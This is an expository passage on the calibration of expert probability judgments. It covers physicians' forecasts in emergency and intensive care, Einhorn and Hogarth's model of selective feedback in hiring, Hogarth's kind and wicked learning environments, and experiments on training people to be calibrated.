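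In one emergency-room study in Dawson's review, physicians who estimated the chance of a heart attack in patients with chest pain were generally well calibrated and discriminated very well (an ROC area of 0.87). They overestimated the risk mainly when they gave probabilities between 30% and 70%. The physicians who overestimated streptococcal infection by 54 points were judging a much less dangerous condition. If fear of missing a disease explained their overestimates, it should have badly distorted the heart attack estimates too, because few diagnostic errors are as dangerous as missing a heart attack.

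Emergency physicians usually learn fairly soon, from blood tests and heart tracings, whether a patient is having a heart attack. The contrast therefore fits an explanation based on feedback better than one based on fear. But it compares different doctors, and the two diseases differ in other ways, including how common they were among the patients.

The economists Mullainathan and Obermeyer also studied decisions about testing for heart attacks, and found that physicians gave too much weight to symptoms that fit the stereotype of a heart attack. Fear of missing a heart attack could explain why physicians test too many people, but not why they rely too heavily on those symptoms. The economists concluded that health policy must allow for physicians' mistakes as well as their incentives.

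Fear of missing a disease also probably doesn't explain overestimates in written cases, where no patient can be harmed, unless doctors carry the habit over from practice. This fear probably raises some estimates, but it cannot explain the whole pattern.

### Survival in intensive care

Doctors in intensive care units predict whether patients will survive, an outcome that is easy to define and that they usually learn within days or weeks. Robert Winkler, who had run the weather experiments with Murphy, studied such forecasts with Roy Poses, a physician, in *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* (1993). Four groups of physicians with different levels of expertise gave each patient a probability of survival. All four groups were reasonably well calibrated and differed mainly in how well they distinguished patients who survived from those who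 died. The most experienced physicians did best overall. Averaging several physicians' probabilities for the same patient improved the forecasts further.

In the intensive-care studies that Dawson reviews, ROC areas were between 0.83 and 0.90, but calibration varied. Doctors and nurses in *Forecasting Survival in the Medical Intensive Care Unit* were fairly good at telling survivors from non-survivors but consistently underestimated the chance of survival.

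Intensive-care doctors have also predicted deaths better than formulas, contrary to the usual result since Meehl. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 12 studies of predictions made within a day of admission. In the seven studies that allowed the comparison, the area under the ROC curve was 0.85 for physicians and 0.63 for scoring systems. The scoring systems may have been unusually weak in these studies. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* (2026) cites a Polish hospital where a standard scoring system reached 0.84, and notes that most published tests of such systems report discrimination without calibration.

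These physicians could also influence the outcomes they predicted. Rocker, Cook and colleagues followed 851 patients on ventilators in 15 hospitals for *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* (2004). When doctors put a patient's chance of survival below 10%, they more often withdrew ventilation, dialysis and drugs that support blood pressure. These low estimates predicted death more strongly than the severity of the illness did. The doctors may have noticed signs that the severity scores missed, but some patients probably died because their doctors had stopped treatment. A prediction that helps cause the death it forecasts will look accurate, so good calibration in intensive care is weaker evidence of skill than good calibration in forecasting rain.

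The pessimistic estimates were not always right. Physicians gave 341 of the 851 patients a chance of survival below 10% at least once, but only 304 patients died in intensive care, so at least 37 of the 341 (about 11%) survived it. However, the physicians made a new estimate every day, and this count uses each patient's lowest estimate.

A study of 303 patients in five intensive care units only partly supports the idea that doctors predict best what they see most often. The American Hospital Association's summary, *Study looks at ability of physicians, nurses to predict outcomes*, reports that physicians predicted death within six months more accurately than any other outcome, including death in hospital, even though they would have learned about deaths in hospital far more reliably. Both physicians and nurses were worst at predicting patients' later mental abilities, which intensive-care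 staff seldom see. Both groups were more accurate when they felt confident.

Outside intensive care, doctors have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In *Acute internal medicine physicians' clinical intuition based on acute care telephone referral* (2024), hospital doctors used a telephone call to estimate patients' risk of dying within 31 days, and on average they overestimated it. In *Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index* (2026), by contrast, 113 of 357 patients with advanced cancer died in hospital, and doctors had expected 69 of those 113 to live for more than three weeks. The doctors' experience made no significant difference to their errors. Looking only at patients who died exaggerates the optimism, because it leaves out those the doctors correctly expected to live. The doctors also predicted how long patients would live, not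 the probability that they would survive, so the figures do not measure calibration.

### Psychotherapists, anaesthetists and radiologists

Psychotherapists can see how a client responds during a session, but feedback on their long-term predictions is, in Kahneman and Klein's words, "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A therapist who thinks a client will stay well for five years may never hear of a relapse, and a client who relapses may have lost a job or a marriage in the meantime. Kahneman and Klein suggest that good feedback on short-term judgments can make such professionals overconfident about long-term ones. They also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who listed clinical psychologists and psychiatrists among the professions whose experts performed poorly. Physicians appeared both on that list and on his list of professions whose experts performed well.

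An anaesthetist works under nearly opposite conditions. If a dose is too high, the patient's blood pressure may fall within minutes, while the anaesthetist is watching the monitor. This rapid feedback should help anaesthetists learn to manage patients, but it does not ensure that they can state good probabilities, which also takes practice at making numerical estimates.

Radiologists may have to look for feedback on their readings, because the biopsy or operation that often confirms what a scan shows is reported first to the doctor who ordered the scan. *Reliability and diagnostic performance of an automated MRI-based classifier compared with radiologists* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.275 and 0.348 for two radiologists who judged brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, and 0.192 for a computer program. Stating 50% for every scan would have scored 0.25. If the radiologists gave yes-or-no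 verdicts, their scores are their error rates, and the comparison penalizes them for not having stated probabilities. Two radiologists are also too few to represent the specialty.

### Trials that gave doctors the answers

Comparisons between specialties cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effects of other differences between them. A few experimenters have instead given the correct answers to some doctors but not others. These trials tested self-assessment by having participants diagnose a case and then rate their confidence in the diagnosis.

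In an early trial by Nederhand and colleagues, some participants saw the correct diagnosis after each of three practice cases. They were then better calibrated on three new cases than participants who had not seen the answers. But the cases were easy, so participants could have improved by giving high ratings every time.

In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) used harder cases. They had 69 trainee family doctors diagnose 12 written cases, randomly assigning them to see or not see the correct diagnosis after each one. Both groups were right a little over 40% of the time. The researchers scored confidence and accuracy on the same scale from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference in calibration. On cases they diagnosed correctly, trainees who saw the answers were underconfident by 0.35, compared with 0.25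 for those who did not. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that seeing their mistakes made the trainees more cautious about every case.

The trial is less discouraging than it looks. One of its two measures, the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, is not a proper score and rewards exaggerated confidence. The other, average overconfidence, was 0.15 with feedback and 0.22 without. With so few participants, that difference could be due to chance, but the results are also compatible with a large benefit.

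Staal, Katarya and colleagues (*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 2023) randomly divided 125 Dutch medical interns into three groups, and 116 finished the study. Each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each diagnosis was right, and the third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation. The interns then each diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

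| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Correct on the last ten | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% |
| Correct diagnosis explained | 68% | 64% |

The interns without feedback were about 8 points overconfident. Those who learned only whether they were right had almost no overall bias, and those who got explanations were about 4 points underconfident. Feedback removed the overconfidence by making the interns better at reading X-rays, without lowering their confidence.

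Staal and colleagues measured calibration differently, by how closely interns' average confidence tracked their average accuracy. By that measure too, both kinds of feedback helped, and explanations helped more. But a group in which everyone is 30 points overconfident can still get a perfect score, so the measure is closer to a test of whether the better interns knew they were better. Feedback did not improve scores on difficult X-rays, although the test included only two.

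Warning doctors about other people's errors seems to do less. In *Using clinical cases with diagnostic errors and malpractice claims* (2025), family doctors and trainees studied cases described neutrally, with a diagnostic error, or with an error that led to a malpractice claim. In a later session, average confidence in the most probable diagnosis was about 55% in all three groups, while average accuracy scores for that diagnosis ranged from 39% to 47%. Neither confidence nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups.

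In the trials by Kuhn and by Staal, doctors received feedback within moments on every practice case, which is far better feedback than clinicians usually get. They were not told what had happened to their own patients weeks or months after they had stated a probability.

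## How outcomes can mislead: from the 1978 selection model to kind and wicked environments

Doctors who never hear how their patients fared get no sign that they were wrong. Other experts see plenty of outcomes, but those outcomes make poor judgment look good. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people trust their own judgment even where research shows it is poor. They considered judgments used to choose an action, such as hiring an applicant. People usually learn what happened after the action they took, but seldom learn what would have happened if they had taken the one they rejected.

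### The manager who cannot see the rejected

In the model, a judge rates each case, accepts those above a cutoff and later sees how the accepted cases turn out. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, list three things besides skill that affect these outcomes: the base rate of success, the selection ratio (the share of cases the judge accepts), and any treatment effect (the effect of acceptance itself on the outcome).

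Suppose 100 people apply to a company, and 60 of them would succeed in the job without help. A manager with no skill at choosing accepts 30, of whom 18 on average would succeed without help. But the company gives each recruit a mentor, and the mentoring turns 6 of the other 12 into successes. The manager sees 24 of the 30 recruits succeed, a hit rate of 80%, but does not see that 42 of the 70 rejected applicants would have succeeded even without a mentor.

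A short formula shows how much skill contributes. Let b be the base rate, s the share of applicants the manager accepts, and t the share of all the potential successes that the manager accepts. Leaving out mentors,

hit rate = b × t / s

A manager with no skill accepts the same share of good applicants as of all applicants, so t equals s and the hit rate equals the base rate, however strict the cutoff. Suppose a skilled manager also accepts 30 people but includes 24 of the 60 potential successes. Then t is 0.4, and the hit rate is 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3, or 80%, without mentors, the same as the unskilled manager's with them. We could tell the two managers apart only by knowing how their rejected applicants would have done. Of those applicants, 51% of the skilled manager's would have succeeded, compared with 60% of the unskilled manager's.

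Outcomes can also discourage a good judge. If only 10 of the 100 applicants would succeed, and a manager's 30 recruits include 8 of them, the manager has done far better than chance. About 27% of the recruits succeed, while only about 3% of the rejected applicants would have. But the manager sees only the recruits' results, which are 22 failures and 8 successes.

A judge who receives selective feedback can still be well calibrated on the cases they see. Suppose the unskilled manager gives every recruit an 80% chance of success. Exactly 80% of recruits succeed, and the Brier score for those forecasts is 0.16. Suppose the manager also gives each rejected applicant a 20% chance, when 60% would have succeeded. The Brier score for these forecasts would be 0.40, while a flat forecast of 60% would have scored 0.24. An auditor who saw only the company's records would conclude that the manager was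 well calibrated.

People's confidence can then grow even when their hit rate stays the same, because of how they remember outcomes. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which people remembered how many times something had happened, not the proportion of times it happened. To turn a count into a probability, people must also consider the times the event did not happen. A manager who mostly remembers successes will have 24 to look back on after one round of hiring and 240 after ten, although the hit rate has not changed. The 1978 model of confidence therefore includes the amount of experience as well as the frequency and importance of good and bad outcomes.

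People can also bring about the outcomes they predict. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. If good service brings larger tips, the tips will confirm his predictions whether or not his judgment is good. He could test his judgment by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, but if it is good, the test will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth were not sure that people who understood this dilemma would choose to learn.

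Many institutions have the manager's problem. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it turned down would have. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024), a machine-learning paper, lists studies of the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, student placement, policing, financial auditing, wildlife conservation and social media moderation.

False confidence can persist for reasons other than selection. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2012) note in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* that employers everywhere use unstructured interviews to screen people, despite vast evidence that they predict poorly. Hidden outcomes could explain this, but they studied another possible cause, "sensemaking". An interviewer who can fit almost any answer into a coherent story will feel confident before seeing any outcomes.

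Overconfidence also appears in people who have had no time to gather selective experience. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reports eight short experiments in which participants were almost uniformly overconfident about a variety of judgments, even after a warning that the tasks were hard. The selection model therefore better explains why experience may fail to cure overconfidence than how overconfidence starts.

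### Noisy outcomes and faulty memories

Someone who sees every outcome may still learn little. In 1980 the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued that people should not expect their judgment to improve with experience, because they learn much less from it than they suppose. A classroom teacher tells students that there is something to learn, what it is, and whether they have learned it. People who learn on the job may have to work out all of this for themselves.

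The difficulty is greatest when a cue predicts the outcome only some of the time. People often look for a rule that always works, so they treat an exception as proof that the rule is wrong. Suppose 80% of applicants with high test scores succeed, and a manager hires high scorers but drops any rule the first time it fails. The chance that the manager still uses this useful rule after ten recruits is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The manager may well replace it with a worse rule that happens to fit the last few cases.

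In four experiments, Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978), in *Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks*, found that telling people a task involved chance did not lead them to adopt a suitable strategy. In *Content and consistency in probabilistic inference tasks* (1980), they presented the task as a situation that participants themselves regarded as uncertain, but the participants' general approach still did not change. A verification table like those weather forecasters used may help, because it shows how often each forecast came true and gives the reader no reason to expect a rule without exceptions.

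Hindsight bias distorts people's memory of the forecasts they compare with outcomes. Once people know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how likely they had thought it was. In an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth published in 1975, students estimated the chances of various possible results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

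Such errors of memory can make a poor record look like a good one. Suppose a manager gives each of ten recruits a 70% chance of success, and five succeed. The forecasts were overconfident by 20 percentage points and had no resolution, and their Brier score was 0.29. A year later, the manager remembers saying 80% for the five who succeeded and 40% for the five who failed. The remembered forecasts are only 10 points too high on average, distinguish the recruits who succeeded from those who failed, and have a Brier score of 0.10.

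Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite evidence that people who do better on intelligence tests are less prone to hindsight bias. Writing down a probability before the outcome is known is a more reliable protection. Weather forecasters did this every day, but most clinicians never did.

### How people fill in the missing cases

Seeing only some outcomes will mislead people only if they treat those outcomes as the full set. In *Constructivist Coding* (2007), Elwin and colleagues tested whether people do this. Participants who learned a decision task from selective, biased feedback performed no worse as a result. They reconstructed their experience from what they knew about the task in general, rather than just storing the outcomes they saw.

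Many people behave as if they imagine a bad outcome for each case they turned down. Almost as many behave as if they have worked out how the sample is biased and corrected for it.

Assuming that every rejected applicant would have failed works well for a manager who is already a good judge. The manager who found 8 of the 10 suitable applicants rejected 70 people, and 68 of them would have failed. If the unskilled manager in the first example made the same assumption, this manager would add 70 imagined failures to the 24 visible successes and think that 94 of the 100 decisions had been right. Only 46 were, because the manager accepted 18 people who would have succeeded unaided and rejected 28 who would have failed. The experiment by Elwin and colleagues used a simple task that people could learn, so its reassuring result may not hold for people who start with no skill.

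Early bad luck can also stop people from gathering the evidence that would correct them. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. A manager who abandons a good new process after an immediate setback will never learn that it would have worked. A manager who is too optimistic about a process will keep using it and find out how well it works.

*The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) studied how such first impressions last. Participants chose repeatedly between two identical options, but the researchers arranged the early results so that one looked better. Participants could win money in one experiment and avoid something unpleasant in another. Their choices showed signs of a lasting bias in the second experiment.

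People may not learn from the outcome of the option they did not choose, even when they can see it. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017) describes an experiment that showed 20 participants such outcomes. They tended to discard information that suggested they had made a mistake. The experiment was small and the choices were simple, but it suggests that a manager who could see how rejected applicants would have done might still not learn from hiring mistakes.

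### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" in his 2001 book, *Educating Intuition*, with a story from the physician and writer Lewis Thomas, which Hogarth and colleagues retell in a 2015 article. In the early twentieth century, a New York physician became known for recognizing typhoid fever in its first stages. He believed the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before predicting typhoid. His predictions were always right because his hands carried typhoid from one patient to the next.

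His predictions were nearly perfect as forecasts. He also saw plenty of clear outcomes in his patients' illnesses, but he had no experience of patients whose tongues he had not touched.

In 2001, Hogarth distinguished kind from wicked environments by the quality of their feedback, including how directly it links outcomes to the judgments behind them. The 2015 article shifted the emphasis to comparing the learning setting, where a person learns how things are related, with the target setting, where the person uses that knowledge to predict or choose. The environment is kind if the two settings match closely and wicked if they differ systematically.

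To compare the settings, a person also has to decide which past cases are relevant. A manager hiring an engineer could consider all previous recruits, only engineers, or only engineers from the candidate's university, and might reach a different estimate from each group.

Hogarth and colleagues distinguish six cases and illustrate them with a manager who hires applicants who score above 10 on a test. The table adds illustrative percentages.

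| Case | What the manager has seen | What the manager has to judge | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All high scorers succeed and all low scorers fail | Applicants of the same kind | Kind |
| B | 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers succeed | Applicants of the same kind, apart from random variation | Kind |
| C | 80% of high scorers succeed; the company hired no low scorers | Applicants with any score | Wicked |
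| D | 80% of high scorers succeed, including those with the very best scores | A new group that lacks the very best scorers | Wicked |
| E | 80% of high scorers succeed, with help from excellent mentors | How well applicants would do without that help | Wicked |
| F | Recruits whom the manager assessed by their looks | Job performance, which has nothing to do with looks | Wicked |

In case A, the manager can state probabilities of 0% and 100% and always be right. In case B, the manager cannot be certain about anyone but can be well calibrated by saying 80% for high scorers and 40% for low scorers.

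In case C, the manager has no evidence about low scorers and may assume that nearly all of them would fail. The manager's own hiring decisions created this gap, but gaps can also arise without any action by the learner. A manager whose past applicants all happened to score above 10 would also have no evidence for judging the first low scorer.

In Case D, the local university has lowered its admission standards, so its best graduates are weaker than before, and the manager has not noticed. Suppose half of the earlier high scorers were in the top range, where 90% succeeded, and half were in the middle range, where 70% did. If the new recruits are all in the middle range, a manager who remembers only the overall figure will keep predicting 80% when 70% will succeed. A manager who remembers a separate figure for each range will predict 70% and still be calibrated. The harm depends on both the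 change in applicants and how much detail the manager learned.

Case E includes the typhoid physician and the waiter, who both changed the outcomes they were predicting. It also includes mixtures of C and D, in which the manager has never seen low scorers perform and does not know that the applicants have changed. Whether a treatment effect spoils calibration depends on which event the manager is forecasting. For example, a forecast of 80% is correct for a recruit who will have a mentor but too high for one who will not.

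Case F fits the scheme less well. A manager who judged recruits by their looks but saw how all of them performed could discover that good-looking recruits did no better than the rest. The manager has a bad cue but adequate feedback, and could be well calibrated by ignoring looks and using the base rate as the estimate for every recruit.

### Why noise alone is not wicked

A noisy but kind environment can produce worse predictions than a wicked one. A manager with complete experience of a test that barely predicts performance (case B) may choose worse recruits than a manager who has never seen a low scorer perform but has an excellent test (case C). Hogarth and colleagues accept this but still call case B kind, because its learning and target settings differ only by chance.

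More experience reduces only one of the two kinds of error. If 60% of applicants would succeed without mentors, the success rate in a random sample of 100 will typically be about 5 percentage points away from that, and in a sample of 10,000 about half a point away. But if mentors raise the rate to 80%, a manager who sees 10,000 recruits with mentors will learn the 80% figure very precisely and get no closer to the 60% rate for unaided applicants.

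Small samples can still mislead a manager in a kind environment. If each recruit has a 60% chance of success, the first five will all succeed about 8% of the time, and a manager who has seen only those five could easily become overconfident. In case B, hiring more people will correct the mistake.

Noise mainly limits resolution. Larrick and Feiler define expertise as superior performance that a person can reproduce. By that definition, no one can be an expert on coin tosses, although anyone can be calibrated by giving heads a 50% chance. They therefore treat the predictability of a task as a limit on expertise separate from the quality of its feedback. Kahneman and Klein also require both predictability and good feedback.

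Hogarth and colleagues count a changing environment as kind, as long as people can learn the pattern of change from past experience. The weather in January is a poor guide to the weather in July, but someone who has lived through several years can learn the seasons.

### How much the labels explain

The change in definition between 2001 and 2015 matters most when feedback is slow. Larrick and Feiler, who follow the 2001 version, call an environment wicked if its feedback is distorted, ambiguous or delayed. One of their examples is the emergency physician, who sees the immediate result of a treatment but not its long-term effects. By the 2015 definition, delay alone does not make an environment wicked. An outcome that arrives after ten years may still represent future cases well if nothing important has changed in the meantime.

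The typhoid physician shows the advantage of the later definition. His feedback was clear and plentiful, so checking for those qualities would not have revealed the problem. The earlier definition is better suited to doctors and therapists who get little feedback on their judgments for years. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore agree on all the facts about a profession but disagree about whether its environment is wicked.

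Popular usage blurs the idea further by using "wicked" to mean difficult or unpredictable. Video games can be extremely hard, yet Larrick and Feiler compare the kindest learning environments to them because they give players many attempts and rapid, clear feedback. The waiter's environment is wicked even though his task feels easy to him because his predictions keep coming true.

The labels "kind" and "wicked" explain little if people apply them only after they know how well someone judges. Suppose a researcher finds that members of some profession are overconfident and concludes that their environment must be wicked. That conclusion only renames the finding unless the researcher can identify a mismatch that would produce overconfidence.

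The theory makes this mistake easy. Hogarth and colleagues treat a kind environment as necessary but not sufficient for accurate judgment, so only accurate judgment in a wicked environment would count against the theory. Errors in either environment are compatible with it, as is accuracy in a kind one.

The experiment by Elwin and colleagues comes close to such a case, because participants did well despite biased feedback. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on what people know about the missing outcomes. This is a reasonable reply, but it means we can't tell whether an environment will mislead a learner without considering what the learner already knows.

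People also learn from others. Larrick and Feiler point out that nobody has to learn from personal experience which mushrooms are poisonous, because earlier generations already did. A medical student likewise starts with the results of thousands of studies. The claim that kind environments are necessary is therefore more convincing for intuitions formed from personal experience than for judgment in general.

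The theory is most informative when researchers identify a mismatch first and use it to predict an error. Larrick and Feiler describe shop managers who estimate demand from past sales. When a product sells out, the managers know demand was higher than their stock, but not how much higher. Suppose a shop stocks 100 coats each winter, and demand alternates between 80 and 140, averaging 110. The shop sells 80 and 100, averaging 90. If the manager then stocks 90 coats, average sales fall to 85, and demand seems even lower. Larrick and Feiler report that people underestimate demand in this situation, even when they know the basic principles of managing stock and have an incentive to be accurate.

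In that example, researchers can use the mismatch to predict which way people will err, and can test the prediction in experiments. The theory is less useful for comparing professions. Hogarth and colleagues say that wickedness varies by degree, but they aim only to classify environments and give no scale for measuring it. A researcher could not use the six cases to work out whether recruiters or family doctors should be more overconfident.

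### Simulated experience

If unrepresentative experience causes errors, representative experience should reduce them. Hogarth and Emre Soyer tested this in a 2011 study, which Hogarth and colleagues summarize. Participants faced probability problems that people usually get wrong. They watched a simulation produce outcomes one at a time, then estimated the probabilities. They gave quite accurate estimates and were confident in them.

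A medical test shows how this can help. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and the test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. Someone who reads this description may conclude that a person with a positive result probably has the disease. In fact the chance is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = about 9%

With a simulation, the same person can watch positive results come up one at a time and see, without needing a formula, that only about 9 in 100 belong to people with the disease. Other researchers have used simulations to help people make financial decisions and understand the consequences of climate change.

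A simulation can give people representative experience only if its designer already knows the true probabilities. A simulation based on the unskilled hiring manager's records would show recruits succeeding 80% of the time but leave out the rejected applicants, so practicing with it would not correct the manager's mistake. Hogarth and Soyer's results show that people can learn probabilities from a representative sample, but in hiring and medicine such a sample is often unavailable.

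The company could collect one by hiring a few of the rejected applicants at random each year and giving them mentors as well. If these recruits did as well as the ones the manager had picked, the manager's choices would not be improving the results. Ten recruits would be too few to settle the matter, but several years of results might be enough.

Larrick and Feiler argue that people experiment too little because they are overconfident that they already understand their options and because failure carries a social penalty. A manager whose recruits succeed 80% of the time sees no need to experiment, and would have to answer for every extra recruit who failed.

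## Experiments in training people to be calibrated, from 1980

A company can find out how rejected applicants would have performed only by hiring some of them. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by asking questions with known answers, and they can choose how much feedback each participant gets. In *Training for calibration* (1980), the psychologists Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people far more information about their own calibration than most doctors or managers ever get.

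Participants answered general-knowledge questions by choosing between two answers and stating the chance that their choice was right. After each session of 200 questions, they saw their calibration curve, their Brier score and their average overconfidence, and spent five to ten minutes discussing the results with a researcher. Participants completed 11 sessions, or 2,200 questions, in the first experiment and three sessions in the second. The two experiments trained 24 people.

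The participants' calibration improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first review. They also did modestly better on several related tasks, but no better on two others. The researchers never told them the correct answer to any question, so performance feedback can evidently improve calibration without outcome feedback. Stone and Opel note that the training did not improve resolution.

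General advice helped much less than a personal record did. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, a report on later work by the same research group, describes an experiment in which people read long instructions on what confidence judgments mean and how the researchers would score them. The instructions had no effect on any measure of performance. In other studies that the report reviews, simply warning people about overconfidence did not help either.

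### Telling 70% from 80%

A short calculation shows why people need a summary of many cases. Suppose a judge says 80% but is right only 70% of the time on such statements. An observer who knows that the true rate is either 70% or 80%, and thinks the two equally likely, learns very little from one outcome. If the statement is true, the chance that the rate is 80% rises from 50% to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 53%

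If the statement is false, the chance falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 40%.

Twenty outcomes are still too few to reliably reveal overconfidence. The judge expects 16 of the 20 statements to be true, and on average 14 will be. But about 24% of the time, 16 or more will be true, and the judge's record will show no overconfidence.

To find out how many cases are enough, we can use the standard deviation of the proportion correct, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true rate p and n statements. This is about 0.46/√n at a true rate of 70% and 0.40/√n at 80%. To keep the chance of mistaking either rate for the other down to 5%, the gap between them must equal 1.645 times the sum of the two standard deviations:

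0.10 = 1.645 × (0.46 + 0.40) / √n

n = about 200

| Statements at one level of confidence | Chance of mistaking 70% for 80%, or 80% for 70% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 30% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 200 | 5% |

The judge needs 200 statements at the same level of confidence. Someone who divides their answers evenly among 50%, 60% and so on up to 100% would have to answer 1,200 questions to get 200 at each level. One of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's sessions would give this person about 33 answers per level, so the proportion correct at each level could easily be off by 8 percentage points by chance.

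The same 200 answers give a much better measure of overall overconfidence. The overall proportion correct will typically be within about 3 points of its long-run value, so a person who claims 80% on average and is right 65% of the time can be fairly sure they are overconfident. The first review may have been so useful because it gave participants enough evidence to lower their confidence in general, though not enough to correct each confidence level separately. By the eleventh session they had enough answers to do that too, so a lack of data does not explain why they improved so little after the first review.

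In theory, bare outcomes contain the same information. Kadane and Lichtenstein note that a judge whose probabilities are mutually consistent, and who knows the outcome of every previous case, should always expect to be calibrated. But this ideal judge makes full use of every outcome, while a person who sees 200 outcomes one at a time, with no written record, would have to remember which cases they had given an 80% probability and how many of those came true.

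### Outcomes and summaries compared

Benson and Önkal compared outcome feedback with performance feedback in a forecasting task. In each of four weekly sessions, participants predicted the winners of 55 college football games and stated the chance that each prediction was right. Some received outcome feedback, a list of their forecasts from the previous week beside the actual scores. Others received performance feedback on their calibration, their resolution, or the covariance decomposition, a different way of splitting the Brier score that separates average overconfidence from random variation in the stated probabilities.

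Feedback on calibration improved calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but did not improve resolution. Feedback on resolution improved neither. This may be because forecasters can learn from it that they gave similar probabilities to their correct and incorrect predictions, but not which facts about the teams would help them tell the two apart.

Over the four weeks, the forecasters who saw only outcomes became less overconfident on average, but their Brier scores and calibration got worse and their probabilities became more erratic. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022) describes these results in its review of earlier work. Average overconfidence can fall while calibration worsens if errors in opposite directions cancel out. Every group got some kind of feedback, so the fall in overconfidence could also have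 come from practice.

Outcome feedback can raise or lower confidence, depending on whether it makes people think they are doing well or badly. Stone and Opel describe an experiment in which participants answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned the answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who did not were overconfident. Five answers are too few to measure anyone's calibration, so the people who learned them were probably reacting to an unpleasant surprise. In another experiment, people who learned the answers on a vocabulary test became more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were.

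### Jurors and an unused equation

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, showed people many more outcomes. Participants imagined they were lawyers guessing whether prospective jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. The jurors were real respondents to a national survey, and participants saw five facts about each, such as age, political party and how often they attended religious services. In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors in a training round and 60 more in a test without feedback. Some could consult a statistical equation that was right about three-quarters of the time.

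About half the students got feedback during the training round, in the form of each juror's real answer. In the test, they were about as overconfident as the students who got no feedback. Among students without the equation, overconfidence averaged 13 percentage points with feedback and 15 without feedback. Among students with the equation, it averaged 11 points with feedback and 12 without.

The students had seen enough cases to discover that they were overconfident. In the test, those without the equation or feedback were right 61% of the time, but their average confidence was 76%. A tally of 120 outcomes would normally expose an error that large. But nobody gave them a tally, so they had to keep count themselves while trying to learn how age and religion related to jurors' opinions.

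In Sieck and Arkes's second experiment, all 148 paid participants received outcome feedback. About half also saw bar charts comparing their average confidence with their percentage correct, and had to state whether they had been overconfident. In the test, this group was about 6 points overconfident, compared with 7 for the others. Sieck and Arkes suspected that some participants had ignored the charts or blamed their results on an unusually difficult set of jurors.

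In the third experiment, the researchers made the charts harder to ignore. About half of the 75 students saw a chart after 60 training judgments and then had to enter from memory their average confidence, their percentage correct, and how far and in which direction they should adjust their confidence. They could not continue until every entry was correct. In the test, these students were 6 points overconfident, compared with 10 for students who had no feedback.

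Both groups were 74% confident on average, but the students with enhanced feedback were less overconfident because they were right more often, 68% of the time instead of 64%. They consulted the equation on 68% of the test cases, while the other students consulted it on 48%. Discovering their own overconfidence seems to have made them more willing to take advice.

The feedback also lowered confidence directly when no equation was available. In a separate check with 54 people, average confidence was 71% with the enhanced feedback and 75% without it, while accuracy was about the same. The drop was small, and people were still far more confident than their accuracy justified.

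It is also uncertain how much better the enhanced charts worked than the ordinary ones. The ordinary charts reduced overconfidence by about 1 point, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so they could have been nearly as effective as the enhanced charts, which reduced it by 4. Sieck and Arkes never compared the two in the same experiment.

### Less bias but more noise

Niu and Harvey found a clearer benefit from outcome feedback. They showed people ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country and asked them to forecast the next year's figure and state the chance that their forecast was within 20% of the true value. Participants did this for 20 countries. Some learned the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts, but nobody got feedback on the last ten.

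The first experiment included 87 people in its analysis. Both groups forecast too much inflation, but those who received feedback overshot by less:

| Average over all 20 forecasts | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast minus true inflation (percentage points) | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Random error in forecasts (percentage points) | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Total error, ignoring direction (percentage points) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
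| Confidence | 48% | 58% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 24 | 33 |

Feedback reduced bias but increased random error, so total error was the same in both groups. Niu and Harvey suggest that the true figures made inflation look more volatile than people had assumed, and that people varied their forecasts more to imitate this volatility. Adding random variation to forecasts does not help predict random movements. Averaging several people's forecasts can remove much of this noise, but not a bias that they all share.

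Feedback also kept overconfidence from growing. Without feedback, overconfidence rose from 29 points in the first ten forecasts to 38 in the last ten, apparently because people assumed they were improving with practice. With feedback, it was 24 points in both halves. The difference remained after the feedback stopped, which suggests that people had learned something and had not just been trying harder because they knew they would see the answers.

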